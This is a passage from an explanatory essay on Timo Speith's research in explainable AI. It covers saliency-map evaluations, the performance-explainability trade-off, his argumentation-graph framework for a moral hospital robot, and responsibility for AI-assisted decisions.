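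| Integrated Gradients | Uses gradients between a blank input and the real one | − | ? | − |
| SmoothGrad | Combines the maps of several noisy copies of an image | + | ? | − |
| Grad-CAM | Makes a heatmap from the last convolutional layer | + | + | − |
| TCAV | Measures how much a chosen concept influences a class | + | + | ++ |
| Feature visualization | Generates an image that fully activates chosen neurons | − | + | −− |

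A question mark means that Speith found no data. TCAV does best because users can ask about whatever interests them, such as gender. LIME can score low for fidelity even though it minimises $L$, a measure of infidelity, because $L$ compares only outputs, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. Speith illustrates this kind of problem with Kant's merchant, who is honest because he fears for his reputation but behaves just like someone who is honest from duty. Speith also cites Amparore and colleagues, who found that many implementations of LIME produce unstable and inaccurate explanations.

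In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the test behind the fidelity scores for Grad-CAM and for vanilla and guided backpropagation. They tested whether saliency maps depend on the model and its training data, and found that some do not. They compare such maps to edge detection, which can outline the objects in a picture without a trained model. Failing the test is strong evidence against a method's fidelity, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the model somehow, so I would read the plus signs for vanilla backpropagation and Grad-CAM as "not yet refuted".

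The low scores for assessability have better support. Kim and colleagues added captions to the corner of images, and four kinds of saliency map highlighted the corner even when the captions were random. The highlighting may be faithful, since the model might use the caption a little, but it makes it hard to judge whether a classification makes sense. Grad-CAM loses its mark because of Cynthia Rudin's objection that the heatmap for the most probable class, say "wolf", often looks much like the one for an absurd alternative, such as "flute".

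Speith acknowledges that most of the scores rest on theoretical points. A single score for comprehensibility also leaves out the target group, which the 2019 definition of explainability had made essential. For example, he gives TCAV a plus but says it isn't necessarily suitable for laypeople, because users have to know which layers of the network to test.

### Testing saliency maps on people

After a 2023 paper with Langer on evaluation methods, Speith turned to what it means to understand an AI system. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) takes an abilities-based approach, which ties understanding to what a person can do. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to saliency maps. If a map helps someone understand an image classifier, she should be better at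 predicting when the classifier will be right.

They recruited graduates in information and communication technology online and analysed the answers of 166. Each participant saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw three pictures from one class with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the classifier gets right. They then judged which of six more pictures it would classify correctly. At the end, they answered questions about trust and satisfaction.

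Kares and colleagues also applied seven mathematical metrics to the maps. One of them, Deletion, blacks out pixels in the map's order of importance and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
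| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method did best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The differences in satisfaction and trust were not significant. For estimating accuracy, Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods, but for single pictures it was significantly better only than LIME. Its advantage over LIME agrees with an earlier experiment by Morrison and colleagues. Kares and colleagues had registered a prediction that guided backpropagation would perform best, but they replaced it with open questions after finding the literature on how people perceive edges and surfaces more mixed than they had thought. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from presentation, because its heatmap lies on top of the original picture, while guided backpropagation shows no picture in the background. Kares and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by placing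 the original above every map.

All the maps left people with a poor grasp of the classifier. The participants were graduates with a technical background, and guessing would make about 50% of predictions wrong. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, concludes that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed them. In one of these experiments, people could adjust how far they agreed with an AI to match its confidence when they saw a confidence score, but not when they saw a saliency map.

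Some researchers hope that metrics could partly replace user studies, which are slow and expensive. Kares and colleagues tested this by checking, for each metric and each method, whether people were better at estimating accuracy for classes with better-scoring maps. Twelve of the 21 relationships were significant, but in seven of those, better scores went with worse estimates. Even these results may overstate how informative the metrics are. There were only twelve classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so one or two unusual classes could produce a significant result.

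They suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness to the model matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with Speith's thesis, which gives the method a minus for fidelity because it failed the sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues. The discrepancy may arise because guided backpropagation mostly highlights edges. Blacking out an object's edges might confuse almost any classifier, so a map could score well on Deletion without revealing much about the particular model. An auditor should probably run the sanity check first.

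### Must an explainable model be less accurate?

Rudin would avoid these problems by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) set out and criticise her argument in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. She holds that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, incomplete and mostly unhelpful, and that people accept them because they wrongly believe that understandable models perform worse. Her most general argument is that if the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do almost equally well at a task, is large, it probably contains at least one simple model.

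Crook and colleagues reply that she gives no independent reason to think the set is large for every task, or that a large set must contain a simple model. Even if a simple model exists, finding it could take far too long, since just finding the best decision tree is NP-hard. A tree that has to draw enough fine distinctions may also no longer be understandable.

They also think some tasks depend on hidden patterns, complex combinations of features that people can't write down. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language processing, without adequate results. Deep networks that learned their own features then did much better.

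This is good evidence about images and language, but weaker evidence about a bail or credit decision based on a few dozen entries in a table. Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as the claim that for *some* real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. Rudin says that explainable models can match opaque ones in *most* applications, so they could both be right. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues note that people often only assume that black-box models perform better, and evaluate interpretable models to test this assumption.

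Crook and colleagues are also more hopeful than Rudin about post-hoc methods. They agree that a saliency map can miss less important features that nevertheless reveal a bias. But they argue that researchers can build a faithful and complete picture of a network's internal structure by systematically using techniques such as feature visualization. In his thesis, from the same year, Speith gives feature visualization the lowest score for assessability, because the images usually reveal nothing about the desideratum in question. The two views are compatible if the images are meant for researchers to analyze further, but then the images don't give a defendant or patient the explanation that Rudin thinks they are owed.

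Crook and colleagues' version of the trade-off between performance and explainability includes time. With a fixed amount of time, a team has to choose between the two, but with more time it may find a model that is better in both respects. Rudin's approach needs experts who can spend a long time refining features by hand. A fair comparison would give another team the same time to explain an opaque model, and Crook and colleagues say that Rudin doesn't consider this.

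They recommend treating the choice as an optimisation problem. A system has a penalty at every moment, which is lower the better it performs and the more explainable it is, and developers should choose the steps that keep the total penalty as low as possible. A court might give more weight to explainability, and a hospital might give more to performance. This is a sensible list of things to consider, but calculating the penalty requires a single number for explainability. The saliency-map study suggests that such a number would be hard to find, because the method with the best metrics was not the one that helped people most.

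## How does he connect explanation with machine ethics, and what does he expect of AI?

Methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM explain models that are already trained. In his dissertation, Speith also asks how to build a system whose decisions are both morally acceptable and explainable from the start. He argues that machine ethics and machine explainability depend on each other. Patients and doctors must be able to check whether they are right to trust a hospital robot, so programming moral limits into it isn't enough. He thinks this would hold even for a robot that behaved as well as any machine could. Explanations also improve when a system decides on moral grounds, because they can refer to those grounds. A patient learns more from hearing that the robot left because its battery was too low to help her than from a list of sensor readings.

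The dissertation works out in detail the framework that he, Baum and Hermanns had sketched in 2018. Speith later returned to what explanations can do for machine ethics in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (2024), a short conference abstract that condenses the dissertation's third chapter. In it, he considers whether machine ethics is worth pursuing at all.

There are serious reasons to doubt that we should build machines that reason morally. Such machines might acquire a moral status, and then people could no longer simply use them. Hackers could reverse a machine's explicit moral principles. People who leave moral judgements to machines might lose the skill of making them, just as people who rely on pocket calculators lose the skill of mental arithmetic. A company that sells one system worldwide could also impose one culture's values on everybody. The dissertation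 cites a study of dilemmas for autonomous cars in which participants from Western and Southern countries preferred to spare younger people, while those from Eastern countries did not.

Speith's main answer is to set a lower goal, which he calls moral alignment. This means making machines' behaviour more desirable from a human point of view, even if only slightly. A robot doesn't need feelings or consciousness for that, so building it creates no new reason to give it rights. He adds that hospitals short of staff will use robots anyway, and that a somewhat better robot is then preferable to one with no moral limits. This argument could easily become an excuse for using a bad robot, but in his dissertation he also says that regulators should keep systems off the market if they don't meet certain standards.

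Explanations help with several of the remaining problems. They can show a developer that someone has tampered with the principles or that the principles are faulty, and they let people stay in control of a decision. They don't settle whose values to program. Speith suggests that a system could apply different values in different countries, which assumes that someone has decided what each country's values are.

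### The medical-care robot

The main example Speith uses to illustrate the dissertation's framework is a robot on a hospital floor with three patients' rooms and a charging station. Patients can call it to tidy up, fetch water, fetch a person, give medicine or resuscitate them. Resuscitation always has the highest priority and uses five units of energy. A call doesn't include the task or its urgency, since patients might otherwise describe everything as urgent. At each decision, the robot can either answer a request or recharge.

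A world state $\omega$ is a complete list of the relevant facts, including the robot's position, its battery level and the task behind each call. The robot has access to only some of these facts, which Speith calls $\theta$, and assigns a probability $P(\omega \mid \theta)$ to every world state that fits them. Its goal is to deal with requests without running out of power. A utility function measures how well each outcome serves this goal, and the expected utility $EU(\varphi \mid \theta)$ of an option $\varphi$ is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

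The robot has moral principles in addition to its goal. Each principle is a function that maps a world state to the options permissible in it. For example, if the task has high priority and the battery suffices for it, one principle permits only answering the request. If the task has low priority and the robot couldn't do it and still get back to the charging station, a lower-ranked principle permits only recharging.

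With complete knowledge, the robot's decision would be simple. It would find the highest-ranked principles that apply, discard every option they don't all permit, and choose the remaining option that best serves its goal. Speith calls the step that rules out options a deontic filter, from the philosophical term for what one ought to do. He assumes that principles of equal rank always leave at least one permissible option, so genuine moral dilemmas can't arise.

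But the robot can't run the filter, because the principles refer to the task that is actually waiting and the robot doesn't know which one that is. Speith therefore replaces the filter with an argumentation graph, which the system builds anew for every decision in three steps:

1. Case distinction: for each possible world state and each principle that applies in it, the system forms an argument. If this is the situation, then this principle permits these options.
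2. Reason aggregation: each argument gets a strength, which is the probability of the world state multiplied by the relevance $r(\psi)$ of the principle $\psi$. Higher-ranked principles have at least as much relevance as lower-ranked ones. The system then adds up the strengths of all arguments that permit an option.
3. Final action: the system adds the option's expected utility and performs the option with the highest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.

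In the simplest version, the moral strength of an option and the final choice are

$$S(\varphi) = \sum_{\substack{(\omega,\psi):\ \psi \text{ applies in } \omega \\ \text{and permits } \varphi}} P(\omega \mid \theta)\, r(\psi), \qquad \varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\,\big[S(\varphi) + EU(\varphi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the robot is outside a patient's room with six units of energy, and the charging station is two units away. There is a 40% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 60% chance that she wants her room tidied, which would also use five units. If she needs resuscitation, the first principle applies, because the robot has enough energy to resuscitate her. If she wants her room tidied, the second principle applies, because the robot couldn't tidy up and get back to the charging station. Suppose also that the first principle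 has a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of 1.

| | Answer the request | Recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from a possible resuscitation | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | none |
| Argument from possible tidying | none | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Moral strength | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The robot recharges, even though there is a 40% chance that the patient is dying. The moral reasons favour answering, but running out of power would be so bad for the robot's goal that recharging has the higher expected utility.

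Speith deliberately adds moral strength and utility together. If the system first filtered options by moral strength, a negligible difference could rule out a far more useful option. That is a fair point about negligible differences, but adding the two also lets utility outweigh large moral differences. The framework doesn't specify how many units of utility a moral reason is worth, so a developer has to decide.

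She can also decide how principles compete. In one version, enough low-ranked principles together can outweigh a high-ranked one, so giving medicine to many patients may come before a single more urgent task. In another, low-ranked principles can never outweigh a high-ranked one, however many there are, which Speith thinks might suit a nuclear power plant. For the robot, he favours a mixture in which some principles compete and others, such as the duty to resuscitate, always come first. Even this mixture protects the duty to resuscitate only from other principles, because the system still adds expected utility at the end.

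He concedes that nobody can guarantee that a robot using this method will try to save a life whenever there is the slightest hope. In extremely dangerous situations, he says, people may rightly demand stronger guarantees, and moral limits should then take absolute priority over the system's goal. His example is autonomous weapons, but a robot that resuscitates patients seems to belong in the same category. With such a guarantee, however, the system may have no permissible option and stop working.

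### What explanation the graph yields

The graph is useful for explanation because the system stores it along with the decision. Speith describes a robot that enters a room to answer a call, notices that the patient needs resuscitation, and leaves to recharge. This looks like a malfunction, or worse. An expert who reads the stored graph could explain that the robot ought to resuscitate whenever possible, but almost certainly didn't have enough power to finish. The robot also ought to avoid running out of power, and it could still reach the charging station.

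Someone might then ask why the robot went into the room with so little power. The graph for the earlier decision shows that the call was most likely about water or medicine, and that the robot could have managed either and still got back. Speith concludes that the hospital would have good reason to trust the robot and keep using it, though the hospital might also decide that the robot should recharge earlier. In the invented case above, the graph would show that expected utility had outweighed a possible emergency, and the hospital could have the weights changed. This is the best illustration of his claim that machine ethics needs explanations, because without the graph nobody could tell whether a robot had been unable to help or had badly chosen weights.

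Speith argues that the framework can, in principle, meet the three criteria he used to judge LIME and the other methods. It does best on fidelity. The graph is the calculation that produced the decision, so an explanation taken from it describes what really happened. The framework is also promising on assessability, since an engineer can change what the robot knows, recompute the graph offline and see what the robot would have done, which isn't possible with a human nurse.

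Comprehensibility is harder to achieve, because Speith admits that laypeople probably couldn't read the graph and that perhaps only an expert could extract such an explanation from it. He therefore proposes a further step, which he calls mapping, to translate the graph for different people. A doctor might hear which critical heart status and which regulation led to the resuscitation, while the patient hears that she had a heart attack and the robot tried to revive her. A translation leaves things out, so it loses some fidelity. Speith compares this to Galileo's law of falling bodies, which is strictly false but good enough near the Earth's surface and much easier to understand than general relativity. The comparison is apt, except that physicists know when Galileo's law fails. Speith leaves open how the mapping would work, so nobody can yet say when a simplified explanation would mislead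 a patient.

The framework also requires a lot of computation. The algorithm goes through every possible world state, every principle that applies in it and every option that the principle permits, and some of these sets may be infinite. Even checking that a large set of principles never conflicts is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Ranking the options under each principle would help ensure that the robot always has something to do, but it can give strange results. In Speith's example, one principle ranks resuscitating the patient first, another ranks helping the doctors first, and both rank comforting the relatives second, so the robot would have to comfort the relatives.

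Speith thinks some of this can apply to systems that learn. A neural network could estimate the utilities while the graph adds the moral reasons, or it could recognise what the robot's camera sees. The graph would then explain how the system weighed its options, but not why the network mistook a sleeping patient for an unconscious one. To explain that mistake, a developer would still need a method for explaining opaque models. If the system learned its moral principles too, Speith says, its explanations would suffer badly, because they depend on people knowing why each principle is there. A network that turns an application directly into a score contains no list of world states, options and principles from which to build a graph.

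The dissertation contains pseudocode for the framework but no working system or user tests. The programs in its appendix implement other people's methods, such as LIME and TCAV. Speith writes that he didn't mean to construct something directly implementable, and he leaves the framework's performance in practice to future research. He also thinks it is unlikely to be widely used in the near future, because machine learning is easier and economic considerations usually drive development. In the 2024 abstract, six years after the first papers, he still lists decision-making based on arguments as one possibility for future research.

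### Who is responsible for a decision made with AI?

Explanations also matter for deciding whom to blame. Speith points out that when an autonomous car has an accident, those who might be to blame include the person in the former driver's seat, the manufacturer, the programmers and the organisation that certified the car. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly be held responsible for what the system did.

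Speith and three co-authors, all sharing first authorship, propose a way to close responsibility gaps in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022). They argue that closing a gap often takes a human in the loop who is directly responsible for each decision the system supports. But to be responsible, a person must, roughly, be in a position to know what she is doing and why it might be wrong. She therefore needs access to an explanation of the system's recommendation. They conclude that explanations in terms of reasons are often the most suitable kind.

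To support this, Baum and colleagues focus on a case in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose a recruiter thinks an applicant is excellent, but the system recommends rejecting her. The recruiter can't tell whether the system has detected something she missed or has made a mistake. She may reject someone unfairly without knowing it if she follows the recommendation, or ignore a good warning if she overrules it. A list of numerical weights would be of little help, but she could weigh the system's reason against her own reasons. If she learns that the system counts a two-year career gap against the applicant, she can ask whether this is a good reason, and she may find that the applicant was on parental leave.

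In *That wasn't me!*, Schmidt also uses recruiters as an example. She argues that if they have an explanation and still follow the system's advice to reject an applicant, they know what is morally at stake, so it is fair to hold them accountable.

The recruiter could perhaps rely on the system's track record instead, since doctors are responsible for prescribing drugs even if nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. This is harder to defend when she disagrees with the system. Its track record shows that it is usually right, but she may usually be right too, and she has to decide about this applicant. This argument is weaker if the system's record is far better than hers, since deferring to it could then be the responsible choice, and weaker still if she has no view of her own to compare with the recommendation.

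A more fundamental objection is that a neural network calculates a score and has no reasons, so an explanation that mentions reasons may convince people without being true of the system. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later paper that Speith co-wrote with Schmidt, Baum and others, argues that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. The paper starts from the premise that people use such systems because of how well they work, and it answers four objections to its view. This makes it more plausible to talk about reasons, but the recruiter also needs to know that the stated reason is the real one. A system can work well and still reject one applicant for a bad reason. Speith's own framework answers this problem more clearly because its reasons are part of the calculation, but recruiters don't have a system like that.

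### What he expects of AI

Speith gave his most general views on AI in an interview with Barbara Steffen at the AISoLA conference, probably in the autumn of 2023. In it he calls the EU's AI Act "forthcoming", and the written version refers to a web page he consulted in March 2024. According to AISoLA's *Preface* (2025), Steffen held 23 filmed interviews there in five days. Software transcribed them and the interviewees then edited the text, so Speith had time to consider his words. The book version, Speith and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Philosophy and Computer Science Expert Timo Speith* (2026), appeared more than two years after the interview probably took place, and his views may well have changed since.

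Steffen asked him how capable AI would become on a scale from one (systems like the ChatGPT of the time) to ten (general AI that surpasses human abilities). Speith called himself "somewhat of a tech optimist" and said eight or nine. By general AI he meant a single system that can do several human tasks, such as playing chess, generating images and detecting cancer, at least as well as humans. He said that in some respects "we're already there", citing systems that diagnose cancer better than highly skilled doctors.

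He was sceptical about superintelligence. In Speith and Steffen, he says that the term often refers to a conscious AI system far more intelligent than humans. His doubt is hard to interpret because someone can doubt that machines will be conscious and still expect them to become far more intelligent than people. In the dissertation, he defines superintelligence by intelligence alone. He treats it as a more theoretical threat, but says that if a superintelligence emerged, it should be able to reason morally. He also discusses whether a superintelligence might matter so much morally that human interests would hardly count in comparison. If so, he writes, that is a reason to prevent one from emerging.

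His optimism about society rested mostly on researchers and legislators. He told Steffen that AI has "a lot of destructive potential". He didn't think the fault lies only with its users, as it does when somebody commits a crime with a hammer, because an AI system can also perpetuate biases from its training data. But many people were working on these problems, with some success. He wanted AI for society and perhaps even by society, through community work and citizen science, rather than the AI of big tech companies that he saw emerging.

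Steffen also asked whether companies needed incentives to slow down. Speith wasn't sure they did. He said competition between companies puts pressure on governments to fund independent research and make laws, so the race might even have a benefit. The book's editors are much more worried, and in the preface to AISoLA they warn of a kind of technological arms race that could get out of control. Speith's point is plausible, but public money for research doesn't by itself give society a say in what the companies build.

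He considered the AI Act promising because it sets obligations according to risk and is, in his view, broad enough to cope with rapid change. He also thought it was an exception to the tendency of law to lag behind technology. An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed an important part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The delay weakens his hope that this law would keep up, though it doesn't refute his view that the Act has the right structure.

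Even in the interview, he didn't expect a law to settle what is ethical. An inaccurate song recommendation is merely annoying, but fairness, robustness and explainability become crucial when the stakes are high. He doubted that anyone could draw up one list of ethical criteria for every level of risk. Expectations may also differ between countries. In 2024, he and Jing Xu compared how German and Chinese AI ethics guidelines treat explainability.
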